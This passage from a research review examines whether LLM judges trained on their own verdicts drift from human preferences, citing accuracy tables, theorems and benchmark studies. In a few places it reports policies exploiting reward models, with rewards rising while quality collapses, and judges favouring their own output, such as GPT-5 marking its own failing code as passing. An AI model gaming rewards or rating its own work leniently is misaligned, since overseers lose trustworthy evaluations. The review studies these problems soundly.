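Each figure for the human votes has a standard error of about half a point. At 70 billion parameters, both judges improved by around eight points on RewardBench but showed no detectable improvement on the human votes. This may be partly because scores on the votes have a ceiling, since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, reached only 68.0%.

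At 8 billion parameters, EvalPlanner gained 13.5 points on RewardBench but lost 0.9 on the votes. A ceiling can't explain this, because J1 gained 3.9 points on the votes from the same training pairs. A possible explanation is that these pairs mostly teach a judge to spot wrong or irrelevant answers, while visitors choosing between two decent answers may care more about tone or detail. J1's result suggests that the training method matters too.

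A judge can learn to agree with these votes more often by training on its own verdicts. In *ConsistRM*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 judges on pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset, without using the human labels as training targets. The judge gave eight verdicts on each pair, and the new label was the sign of their average plus the average of the labels the pair had received earlier in training. After four passes through the data, agreement with the PPE votes had risen from 63.8% to 67.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 63.3% to 65.1% for the 4-billion-parameter model. Training on the human labels instead gave 65.4% and 64.7%.

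A simpler method, which used only a majority vote of the current verdicts, raised the larger model to 65.0% but lowered the smaller one to 61.8%. Self-labelling can therefore move a judge away from human preferences even when models wrote all the answers. Liang and colleagues attribute this to labels that grew more biased during training. Their own method also relied partly on human labels, because they first removed every pair on which the untrained judge had matched the human label in all eight attempts.

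The closest match to Meta-Rewarding's rise and fall comes from models that judge answers about images. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) ran four rounds with an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts images. For open-ended questions, the model described a picture and then wrote a second description with deliberate errors, such as colonial buildings in place of skyscrapers. For questions with short answers, the team paired the model's most common answer with a different one. The judge trained on reasoning that picked the answer intended to be better, regardless of which answer came first.

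On Multimodal RewardBench, whose labels come from known answers or human experts, overall accuracy rose from 49.9% to 53.9%. In the general category, which covers correctness and preference, accuracy rose from 59.0% to 62.5% in round 1 but was 59.1%, 59.9% and 59.1% in the next three rounds. Within that category, accuracy on correctness rose from 54% to 64% for one source of questions and fell from 58% to 52% for another, whose photographs were more varied. Lin and colleagues suspect that the judge had not trained on enough kinds of images. That would also be a distribution shift, but in the prompts rather than in who wrote the answers.

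### How soon the gains stop

Wang and colleagues' judge made two-thirds of its total gain on RewardBench in the first round, and no round after the third added more than 0.6 points. Saha and colleagues' EvalPlanner rose from 84.0% to 92.3% after supervised fine-tuning and one round of DPO, and to 93.9% after a second round of DPO. Because the second round also added new training pairs, they ran a single round on all the pairs, which reached only 92.5%. Most of the second round's benefit therefore came from fresh reasoning by the updated judge. Saha and colleagues left further rounds to future work.

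The gains don't always decline smoothly. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the first round of self-labelling added 4.5 points on average. The second round added the least, and one model lost accuracy. Gains rose again in the third round, after the team switched to pairs that were harder to tell apart. Lin and colleagues found that the first round improved accuracy by about 10% in relative terms and later rounds by about 3% each, with diminishing returns after the fourth.

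The same slowdown appears in a task that doesn't involve human preferences. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model trained on its own answers to logic puzzles, which have a single correct solution. Three rounds of DPO without the solutions raised accuracy from 31.0% to 44.1%, and the first round contributed most. Adding a round that used the true solutions raised it to about 53%, so the model still had plenty of room to improve when the gains from its own feedback were shrinking.

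*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports an even earlier plateau for a different kind of loop that repeatedly refines the "skills" guiding a judge's evaluations. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 soon levelled off and then fluctuated. The researchers think that it is easy to find a workable procedure but hard to find one that fits human preferences better, and that choosing refinements on a small set of examples led to overfitting.

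Judges can still make large gains on tasks where answers can be marked right or wrong. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes TIR-Judge, which can run code before giving a verdict. One version alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on its own successful judgements, with no stronger model as a teacher. The accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way rose from 65.5% to 75.7% on the part of PPE with checkable answers. The training data included human-labelled pairs. The researchers concentrated on reasoning tasks, so the result is only weak evidence about transfer to human preferences.

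Shrinking gains are weak evidence of drift, because gains also shrank for Wang and colleagues' judge, which wrote none of the answers it trained on and restarted from the same weights every round. The more specific claim, that a judge gets worse on human-written answers, still rests on Meta-Rewarding. None of the other experiments took a model that writes and judges its own answers and tested its judging on human-written text after a third round of DPO.

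The table below puts the studies together. Where a study published figures for each round, they follow the starting figure in order.

| Study and test set | Rounds | Who wrote the answers | Who or what ranked them | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Rewarding, Open Assistant | 4 | People | Volunteers | 63.2, then 57.7, 66.6, 63.4, 63.0 |
| Yuan and colleagues, Open Assistant | 2 of DPO | People | Volunteers | 78.7, then 80.4, 81.7 |
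| Huang and colleagues, Stack Overflow | Up to 3 | People | Site users' votes | 67.6 to 70.0 |
| Huang and colleagues, Reddit TL;DR | Up to 3 | Models and people | Paid labellers | 59.0 to 67.7 |
| Huang and colleagues, Anthropic HH | Up to 3 | Models | Crowdworkers | 57.5 to 69.0 |
| Huang and colleagues, *UltraFeedback* | Up to 3 | Models | GPT-4 | 63.5 to 72.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, MT-Bench | 5 | Models | Human voters | 77.8, then 79.0, 78.7, 78.9, 77.5, 78.9 |
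| Wang and colleagues, *HelpSteer2* | 5 | Not fixed by the rating guide | Annotators | 65.5, then 68.4, 69.5, 70.8, 71.4, 71.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, RewardBench | 5 | Mostly models | Benchmark builders | 75.4, then 83.9, 86.0, 87.5, 87.7, 88.3 |
| Saha and colleagues, RewardBench | 2 | Mostly models | Benchmark builders | 84.0, then 92.3, 93.9 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues, EvalPlanner on PPE votes, 70B | 2 | Models | Human voters | 65.9 to 65.6 |
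| Whitehouse and colleagues, J1 on PPE votes, 70B | One run | Models | Human voters | 65.9 to 66.3 |
| Whitehouse and colleagues, J1 on PPE votes, 8B | One run | Models | Human voters | 56.4 to 60.3 |
| Liang and colleagues, PPE votes, 8B | 4 passes | Models | Human voters | 63.8 to 67.7 |
| Lin and colleagues, Multimodal RewardBench, general | 4 | Mostly models | Known answers or experts | 59.0, then 62.5, 59.1, 59.9, 59.1 |
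| *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, PPE correctness, 8B | Repeated cycles | Models | Known answers | 65.5 to 75.7 |
| *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, logic puzzles | 3 | The model under test | Known solutions | 31.0 to 44.1 |
| *Beyond Rubrics*, RewardBench 2 | Repeated refinement | Mostly models | Benchmark builders | Early plateau, then fluctuation |

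## Does poorer agreement with human data matter if the model judges only its own answers?

Poorer agreement with human data may matter little, as long as the judge still agrees with people about the answers that the policy now writes. In a self-training loop, the judge ranks only its own policy's answers, so it can get worse at ranking forum posts or another model's summaries and still choose well. But few studies have checked whether the judge still agrees with people about the new answers, because most use models as raters.

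### How West-of-N makes its training pairs

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) used a preference model's own rankings to create training data for a better reward model. It first trained a base preference model on half of a human-labelled dataset to predict which of two answers people would prefer. For each prompt in the other half, the policy wrote 64 answers, and the base model picked the best and the worst through a knockout tournament. These two formed a preference pair without any human label. The paper then trained a new reward model, which scores one answer at a time, on equal numbers of human-labelled and model-labelled pairs.

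The method uses the best and worst of 64 answers because the base model makes mistakes when it judges answers. It may well misrank two average answers, but it is less likely to confuse the best with the worst.

The main experiments used T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, and the Reddit TL;DR summaries. Other models wrote most of those summaries, so the results are better evidence about off-policy text in general than about human writing.

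### Accuracy and answer quality part ways

Pace and colleagues measured each reward model's accuracy on held-out human-labelled pairs. They also used each model to select the highest-scoring of 64 new answers. A rater then compared that answer with a single answer from the policy before reinforcement learning.

Both raters were models. The Autorater was a smaller T5 model trained on the held-out human labels, and the other was GPT-4, prompted with a few example judgements. The win rates below come from the Autorater.

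| Training data | Accuracy on human-labelled pairs | Win rate of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human-labelled pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus self-labelled pairs of two random answers | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best of 64 against a random answer | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best of 64 against worst of 64 | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Plain self-labelling with two random answers made results slightly worse, because the base model had to label every pair, including the ones it found hard. Pairing the best answer with a random one raised the win rate by 1.8 points but lowered the other measure. Each win rate comes from 1,000 prompts and has a standard error of about one point, so that rise could be chance. The full method improved both measures, and its gain of 5.2 points in win rate is too large to be chance.

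Repeating the procedure shows more clearly that accuracy on human data and the quality of the selected answers can diverge. After reinforcement learning, the updated policy generated new answers, and the latest reward model became the base model. With further rounds, the gain in accuracy on held-out human data shrank, while the answers the reward model picked from 64 candidates kept improving.

Pace and colleagues attribute this to the answers in the training pairs. The policy's own answers were orders of magnitude more likely under the policy than the answers in the human-labelled dataset. Small differences in style can produce a gap this large because they multiply over a whole answer. If each word in a 30-word summary is 20% less likely, the whole summary is about 800 times less likely.

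They also tried keeping only some of the self-generated pairs. Keeping the pairs that the policy was most likely to write raised accuracy on human data less than keeping those with the most confident labels, but the reward model picked better answers. This fits their explanation, since the reward model will later have to judge the answers that the policy is most likely to write.

### When are the self-made labels right?

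The paper includes a theorem about the labels. Let $P_\theta(a \succ b \mid x)$ be the base model's estimate of the probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, and let $P^*$ be the true probability. Suppose that the estimate is never off by more than $\epsilon$:

$$|P_\theta(a \succ b \mid x) - P^*(a \succ b \mid x)| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every prompt and every pair}$$

Then, as the number of sampled answers grows without limit, the label on the best-worst pair is correct with probability at least $1 - 2\epsilon$.

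If $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the policy can write two answers such that everyone prefers the first ($P^* = 1$), the guarantee is 80%. The base model must give that pair an estimate of at least 0.9. West-of-N selects the pair with the highest estimate, so the selected pair's estimate is also at least 0.9. The true probability for the selected pair can be up to 0.1 below its estimate, so it is at least 0.8.

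The first step requires a pair on which everyone agrees, but the theorem doesn't list this assumption. If people would split 70 to 30 on the most lopsided pair the policy can write, the same argument guarantees only 50%, no better than a coin toss.

A similar method can fail to improve a reward model when the best and worst answers are about equally good. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeatedly paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers from a policy in training and updated the reward model on them. Its average accuracy over six benchmarks stayed at 76.0%, and its agreement with the PPE human votes stayed at 68.4%. The researchers explain that this method widens the gap between two answers' scores even when both answers are right or both are wrong, so the reward model learns superficial differences.

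The theorem's bigger weakness is that it assumes a limit on the error for every pair. Training on human labels keeps the error low only on average, over answers like those in the training data, and after a distribution shift the policy writes other kinds of answers. If the base model can be off by 0.5 on these new answers, the guarantee falls to zero, however accurate the model is elsewhere.

Selecting the pair with the highest estimate makes this worse. Sixty-four answers form 2,016 pairs. If the error exceeds 0.1 on just 1% of them, each prompt has about 20 such pairs, and selection is more likely to pick the ones that the model overrates. But Pace and colleagues saw no sign of this with up to 64 answers. By GPT-4's judgement, the labels kept getting more accurate as the number of answers grew.

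The theorem covers the labels from one base model. The next round has a new base model and a new policy, so the error bound has to hold again for the new model on different answers. Accuracy on the original human data is an average over other pairs, so it can't confirm that the bound holds, and a fall in it doesn't prove that the bound has failed.

### Why accuracy on other answers can mislead

Training uses the judge's scores only on answers that the policy writes. This is the main argument against evaluating the judge by its agreement with off-policy human data, and a controlled experiment supports part of it.

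In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of answer pairs. Some pairs came from the policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the rest from *UltraFeedback*, whose answers other models wrote. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, labelled all the pairs and set the standard in every test, so the same standard applied to every mixture.

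| Share of training pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on *UltraFeedback* answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

A reward model trained only on the policy's answers did 13 points worse on off-policy answers than one trained only on off-policy answers. No person wrote any of the answers, so a gap like this can arise without human-written text. Most of the loss came from removing the last quarter of the off-policy pairs. With an even mixture, the reward model gained 5.3 points on the policy's answers and lost almost nothing on the off-policy ones.

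Razin and colleagues then trained policies with these reward models. Those that were accurate on *UltraFeedback* but poor on the policy's own answers worked poorly for training. But accuracy on the policy's answers didn't predict how much the policy improved well either, with a rank correlation of only 0.20. The spread of the reward model's scores was a better predictor, at 0.71. These correlations rest on a handful of reward models, including one built to be perfectly accurate with very little spread.

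They measure spread as the variance of the scores over answers that the policy is likely to write:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Reinforcement learning is slow when a judge gives all likely answers nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance of the scores to the power $-1/3$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold. The result applies to policy-gradient methods, which use the size of each score, whereas DPO uses only which answer won.

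A related theorem shows when mistakes on unlikely answers are harmless. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, compared a policy that trains on faulty scores with one that trains on correct scores. Let $Z$ be the set of answers with wrong scores. In a simplified model with one prompt, the two policies stay within a distance $\delta$ of each other if the starting policy's probability of writing any answer in $Z$ satisfies

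$$\pi_0(Z) \le \frac{2\delta}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest scoring error, $T$ is the training time, and $B$ bounds the size of the numerical features describing the answers. The guarantee supports ignoring a judge's mistakes on text that the policy would almost never write. But it weakens quickly as training continues. With $B = 1$, each extra unit of training time divides the permitted probability by about 22,000. The guarantee therefore suits a short run much better than a loop of many rounds, though training outside its limits won't necessarily harm the policy.

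Long training also raises a problem that measuring accuracy on the current answers would not reveal. Suppose people would prefer plainer answers than any the policy now writes. A judge that undervalues plain answers might still rank the current ones well, but it would never steer the policy towards the plainer style. Human-written answers are one of the few places where this flaw could show up.

### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

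If off-policy accuracy is a good measure of a reward model, models that score well on benchmarks should train better policies. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) shows that how well benchmark scores predict performance depends on how the reward model is used. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers, their benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

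They then trained policies with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard RLHF method. Each policy started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which scored 54.1 before this training. The table shows three of the reward models. The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they aren't comparable with each other.

| Reward model built on | RewardBench 2 | PPE human votes | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
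|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, low benchmark score | 49.8 | 59.5 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu, high benchmark score | 68.0 | 62.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6 | 63.2 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The reward model built on Llama did best on the benchmark, on human votes and at picking answers, but it barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should start from the same line of models as the policy. Self-rewarding loops always meet this condition because the same model is both judge and policy. The drawback is that reward models tend to rate text from their own base model more highly than other reward models do.

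Picking the best of 16 answers leaves the policy unchanged, whereas PPO can move it towards answers that the reward model scores too highly. In line with this, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy is a better predictor of results from picking answers than of results from PPO. West-of-N is therefore limited evidence about repeated rounds, because the improvement it found over further rounds was in picked answers.

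Other studies also show that a judge's benchmark score can fail to predict how well the policy it trains will perform. *R-Align* (2026) compares two judges with similar benchmark scores by using each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. One policy kept improving and the other collapsed, although both earned steadily higher rewards from their judges. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had human voters on Chatbot Arena evaluate the trained policies. Among the top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies.

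A better-matched benchmark may better predict the trained policy's quality. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with that quality than other benchmarks' scores do. Shang and colleagues also found that pairs from the policy's training prompts predicted its improvement better than RewardBench 2 did.

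But making the test more on-policy doesn't solve the problem. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and found that giving more weight to test answers the policy was likely to write didn't consistently make accuracy a better predictor of the policy's improvement. No version of accuracy they tried had a correlation above 0.4 with that improvement, and some correlations were negative. Reweighting can't supply answers missing from the test set, so fresh on-policy pairs might still help. But the result suggests that unlikely answers are not the main reason accuracy predicts so poorly.

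The experiment closest to the question of human authorship used short stories. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges on pairs of human-written Reddit stories, then used each judge to train a policy on stories the policy itself had written. A larger "gold" model labelled the judges' training pairs and later rated the policies. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on the human-written stories at every size, but judges that gave only a verdict produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause.

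The same thing happened within a single judge's training. An earlier version with 79.2% accuracy on the human-written stories trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

### Who checks the new answers?

All this weakens the case for evaluating the judge by its accuracy on off-policy human data, but it doesn't show that the judge still agrees with people. Only human labels on the policy's new answers can show that, and West-of-N had none. Its Autorater was trained on human labels for older, off-policy summaries. If those summaries differ too much from the policy's answers to test the reward model, they are also a doubtful basis for training the Autorater.

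The Autorater agreed with people on 71.3% of held-out TL;DR pairs. If it did equally well on the picked answers and its mistakes were random, even an answer that people always preferred would win only 71.3% of the time. West-of-N's reported win rate was 90.4%, so either these comparisons were easier or the Autorater's mistakes favoured the same answers as the reward model's. Easier comparisons are likely, because the best of 64 answers should usually beat a random one. But the reward model and the Autorater both learned from TL;DR labels, so they may share some mistakes. GPT-4 is a more independent check, though its preferences also differ from people's.

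*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises a similar concern about ordinary RLHF. Researchers often evaluate a reward model by testing the policy it trains. Because human approval supplies both the training signal and the test, the two are likely to share the same failures. Replacing the human raters with models adds the models' own biases.

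Meta-Rewarding has the same gap, because GPT-4 rated its policy's answers. The policy kept gaining on AlpacaEval 2 while its judge's agreement with volunteers fell. Wang, Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern with SAVE, their method for updating a reward model on a policy's answers. In one experiment, the reward model's agreement with the PPE human votes fell from 68.4% to 67.5%, but a new policy trained with the updated model reached a length-controlled win rate of 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.3% for one trained with the original. GPT-4.1-mini rated those answers, and Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that human preference studies would give stronger evidence.

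The short stories show why the choice of rater matters. The gold model agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but those pairs contained only human-written stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy version that the gold model rated highest opened with the same line. Readers who saw several of these stories might have rated them lower. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge, it agreed with the gold model on only 42.

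Human raters could test this directly by ranking pairs of answers from the latest policy. About 640 independent pairs, the apparent size of Meta-Rewarding's human test, would be enough to estimate the judge's agreement with people to within about four percentage points.

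## Why would training on its own answers make a judge worse at ranking human-written ones?

A judge trained on its own answers could get worse at ranking human-written ones if it learns to reward a particular style. Two answers from the same policy tend to be similar in style, so this bias rarely changes which one wins. Human-written answers vary more, so the same bias can lead the judge to rank the worse answer first. Researchers have measured that people and models write differently and that the way an answer is written affects how judges rate it, but the claim that rounds of self-training strengthen this effect is only an inference.

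### Accuracy as a weighted average

Let $z$ be a prompt with two answers, and let $a(z)$ be 1 if the judge ranks the answers as people would and 0 if it doesn't. The self-training loop produces the pair $z$ with probability $p(z)$, and a test set of human-written answers contains it with probability $q(z)$. The judge's accuracy on the test set is then

$$A_q = \sum_z q(z)\,a(z) = \sum_z p(z)\,w(z)\,a(z), \qquad w(z) = \frac{q(z)}{p(z)}$$

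Accuracy on human-written pairs therefore equals accuracy on the judge's own pairs, with each pair weighted by $w$. A weight of 14 means a pair is 14 times as common in the test set as in training. Where the policy almost never writes as people do, $p$ is close to zero and $w$ is very large, so training provides very little information about the pairs with the most weight.

The formula requires $p(z) > 0$ for every pair in the test set, and common sampling settings break this condition. Top-p sampling at 0.9, for example, draws each word from the smallest set of likely words that together hold 90% of the probability, and gives every other word a probability of zero. If a human-written answer contains even one of those excluded words, the policy can never sample that answer.

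Effective sample size measures how much information is left in $n$ training pairs when their weights are uneven:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i^2}$$

$n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $n$ when all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one pair's weight is far larger than the rest combined. An estimate of human-test accuracy from $n$ of the judge's own pairs is roughly as precise as one from $n_{\text{eff}}$ human-written pairs.

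### An example with two kinds of pair

Suppose the two answers in some pairs share a style, while in other pairs one answer is, for example, a short paragraph and the other a list with headings. The figures below are invented.

| | Same style | Different styles | All own pairs | All human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the judge's own pairs | 95% | 5% | 100% | – |
| Share of human-written pairs | 30% | 70% | – | 100% |
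| Accuracy before self-training | 70% | 66% | 69.8% | 67.2% |
| Accuracy after self-training | 76% | 60% | 75.2% | 64.8% |

The judge gains 5.4 points on its own data and loses 2.4 points on human-written data because the two datasets contain different proportions of each kind of pair. Its accuracy on each kind is the same in both datasets.

Pairs whose two responses differ in style get a weight of $0.70/0.05 = 14$, and pairs whose responses share a style get a weight of $0.30/0.95 \approx 0.32$. With these weights, a thousand of the judge's own pairs have an effective sample size of about 101. If only 5 of those pairs differed in style instead of 50, the effective sample size would be about 10.

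The shift explanation only works if training does some harm, because a lack of information alone doesn't make a judge worse. If accuracy on pairs with different styles had stayed at 66%, accuracy on human-written pairs would have risen to 69.0%. Accuracy on human-written pairs falls below its starting level only if accuracy on pairs with different styles drops below about 63.4%. Training on the judge's own pairs would do little to prevent such a drop, because a six-point loss on 5% of the data lowers overall accuracy by only 0.3 points.

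### How training on one pair changes the ranking of another

A formula from Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, shows how the harm could arise. A reward model turns each answer $y$ into a list of numbers $h_y$, its hidden representation, and computes the score as a weighted sum of those numbers. Suppose that training changes only the weights in that sum. One small training step on a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ then changes the score of any other answer by

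$$\Delta r(y) = \eta\, g\, \langle h_y,\; h_{y^+} - h_{y^-} \rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step, and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model currently ranks the training pair wrongly. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when two lists of numbers point in similar directions. Now take two human-written answers to one prompt, a better one $y_a$ and a worse one $y_b$. Subtracting one change from the other gives

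$$\Delta\big[r(y_a) - r(y_b)\big] = \eta\, g\, \langle h_{y_a} - h_{y_b},\; h_{y^+} - h_{y^-} \rangle$$

The step improves the ranking of the human-written pair if its better and worse answers differ in a similar way to the training answers, and harms it if they differ in the opposite way. Suppose one answer about the wine stain beat another mainly because of its headings. Training on that pair raises the scores of other answers with headings, including human-written ones that give bad advice.

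A judge that writes out its grade, as in Meta-Rewarding, computes its scores differently, so the formula describes it only loosely. But the same point holds for any judge whose score mixes quality with style. Let $v(y)$ be the quality of an answer, $m(y)$ how closely it resembles the model's own style, and $\lambda$ how strongly the judge rewards that resemblance. The judge prefers $y_a$ to $y_b$ when

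$$v(y_a) - v(y_b) + \lambda\,\big[m(y_a) - m(y_b)\big] > 0$$

If $y_a$ is better by 0.5 but $y_b$ scores 1 higher on resemblance to the model's style, the judge ranks them correctly at $\lambda = 0.3$ and wrongly at $\lambda = 0.7$. For two answers from the same policy, the term in square brackets is usually close to zero, so $\lambda$ can grow with little effect on the ranking.

A general bias against human writing would not lower accuracy on Open Assistant, because both answers in each test pair are human-written and an equal penalty on both cancels out. The bias lowers accuracy only when one person writes more like the model than the other does.

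### A change in the answers or a change in what people want

The weighted average accounts only for a change in the answers (covariate shift). If the standard for preferring one answer to another also changes (concept shift), reweighting can't account for the whole gap.

Let $A(p, \text{GPT-4})$ be the judge's agreement with GPT-4 on the policy's answers, and define the other terms in the same way. The gap between that figure and agreement with people on human-written answers has two parts:

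$$A(p,\text{GPT-4}) - A(q,\text{people}) = \big[A(p,\text{GPT-4}) - A(q,\text{GPT-4})\big] + \big[A(q,\text{GPT-4}) - A(q,\text{people})\big]$$

Suppose the judge agrees with GPT-4 on 75% of the policy's pairs and 70% of human-written pairs, but agrees with people on only 63% of the human-written pairs. Then 5 points of the 12-point gap come from switching to human-written answers, and 7 come from comparing the judge with people instead of GPT-4. Only the 5 points support the distribution shift explanation. The Meta-Rewarding team didn't measure the judge's agreement with GPT-4 on human-written pairs, which is the 70% in this example.

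### How differently do people and models write?

In recent comparisons, models write more than people do, and with less variety. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compares people's answers to general questions with those of twelve models. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compares human peer reviews of research papers with reviews by twelve models, and *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) compares students' coursework with model-written versions.

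| Text | Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to general questions | Average length, with people's set to 1 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Answers to general questions | Variety of wording, out of 100 | 89 | 80 |
| Answers to general questions | Variety of meaning, from 0 to 1 | 0.971 | 0.951 |
| Peer reviews | Average length in words | 155 | 194 to 516 |
| Peer reviews | Distinct words as a share of all words | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.70 |
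| Student reflections | Average length in characters | 440 | 1,578 to 2,329 |
| Students' short answers | Average length in characters | 92 | 204 to 306 |

Longer texts repeat more words, so length probably explains part of the gap in distinct words. But Schaffelder and Gatt found that total vocabulary grew faster in human text than in model text as they added more of each. The gap in meaning is small, probably because the questions limit what a sensible answer can cover.

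The extra length of model-written answers is often elaboration. In one coursework exercise, students chose the more readable of two pieces of code. One student mentioned only the spacing between parts of the function. A model gave the same reason, then listed the declarations, the loop and the conditional statement that the line breaks separated.

Models also differ from one another in style. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the longest peer reviews, but their readability was closest to that of human reviews. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the shortest model reviews, in unusually long and complex sentences.

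Likelihood gives a more general measure of distance than length or vocabulary. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token, a word or piece of a word. A perplexity of 7 corresponds to choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Schaffelder and Gatt report these medians:

| Model reading the text | Its own answers | Other models' answers | People's answers |
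|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.32 | 2.60 | 7.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.21 | 2.11 | 5.44 |

These figures add to West-of-N's likelihood gap by showing that human-written answers are further from a model's own than other models' answers are.

Perplexity overstates the shift, however, because human writing is hard to predict. Even a perfect model of how people write would have a perplexity well above 1, and $w$ depends on the gap between that model and the policy. Suppose the perfect model had a perplexity of 5 on the answers where Llama 3.1 8B has 7.04. Each token would then be about 1.4 times as likely under human writing as under the policy, on average. Over 100 tokens, these ratios multiply to a typical weight of about 700 trillion.

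Weights that large would leave an effective sample size close to 1 in any realistic dataset, yet Meta-Rewarding's final judge still agreed with people on 63% of human-written pairs. Judges don't need to have trained on similar strings of words, because they can use features that both kinds of text share, such as relevance or correctness. The relevant difference is how often each combination of features occurs in the two datasets, so the example above sorts pairs by style instead of by exact wording.

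A text's likelihood under a language model is also a fairly reliable sign of whether a model wrote it. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) reports a test that used only average log-likelihood under Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. This score ranked a model-written text above a human-written one about 95% of the time, but only 71% after paraphrasing, so much of the signal lies in the exact wording. A judge that shares its weights with the policy could pick up the same signal even without being trained to.

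### Do judges respond to authorship?

Ordinary reward models give human-written and model-written text different distributions of scores, even though they aren't trained to tell the two apart. *ReMoDetect* (2024) shows this for news, essays and stories.

Schaffelder and Gatt tested whether judges prefer model-written text, and how this depends on their training. They fine-tuned some Llama 3.1 judges on answers from different sources, then had all the judges compare summaries of 100 news articles, two at a time and in both orders. Self-preference is the average score of Llama's own summaries minus that of the other summaries. Pro-synthetic bias is the average score of all model-written summaries minus that of the human-written ones. For both measures, zero means no preference.

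| Judge | Source of the fine-tuning answers | Self-preference | Pro-synthetic bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.558 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The same model | 0.193 | 0.368 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Several models of similar size | 0.159 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | People | −0.013 | −0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No fine-tuning | 0.238 | 0.620 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | The same model | 0.179 | 0.613 |
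| Llama 3.1 70B | Several models of similar size | 0.126 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | People | 0.060 | 0.498 |

Human-written answers reduced both biases most. But the smaller judge then chose summaries from every source about half the time, so it may have lost much of its ability to tell good summaries from bad ones. The larger judge kept most of its preference for model-written text.

The team didn't compare the judges' choices with independent ratings of the summaries, so some of that preference may be deserved. People sometimes prefer model-written text too. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), raters scored answers to questions about diabetes without knowing who had written them. They gave the model's answers an average quality score of 4.37 and the clinicians' answers 3.58.

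*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) controlled for quality by having three other models compare the same answers. Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answers over those of a Llama model 52.3% of the time, while the outside models chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. If anything, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. But the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, chose its own answers 41.7 points more often than the outside models chose them, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. The outside models are an imperfect standard, since they agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons.

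Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how often judges marked failed requirements as met, using requirements that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake about its own code as about code from unrelated models, though 97% of its verdicts overall were right. On simpler requirements, such as avoiding commas, most judges favoured their own answers only slightly, and the bias was statistically significant for just two of the twelve judges.

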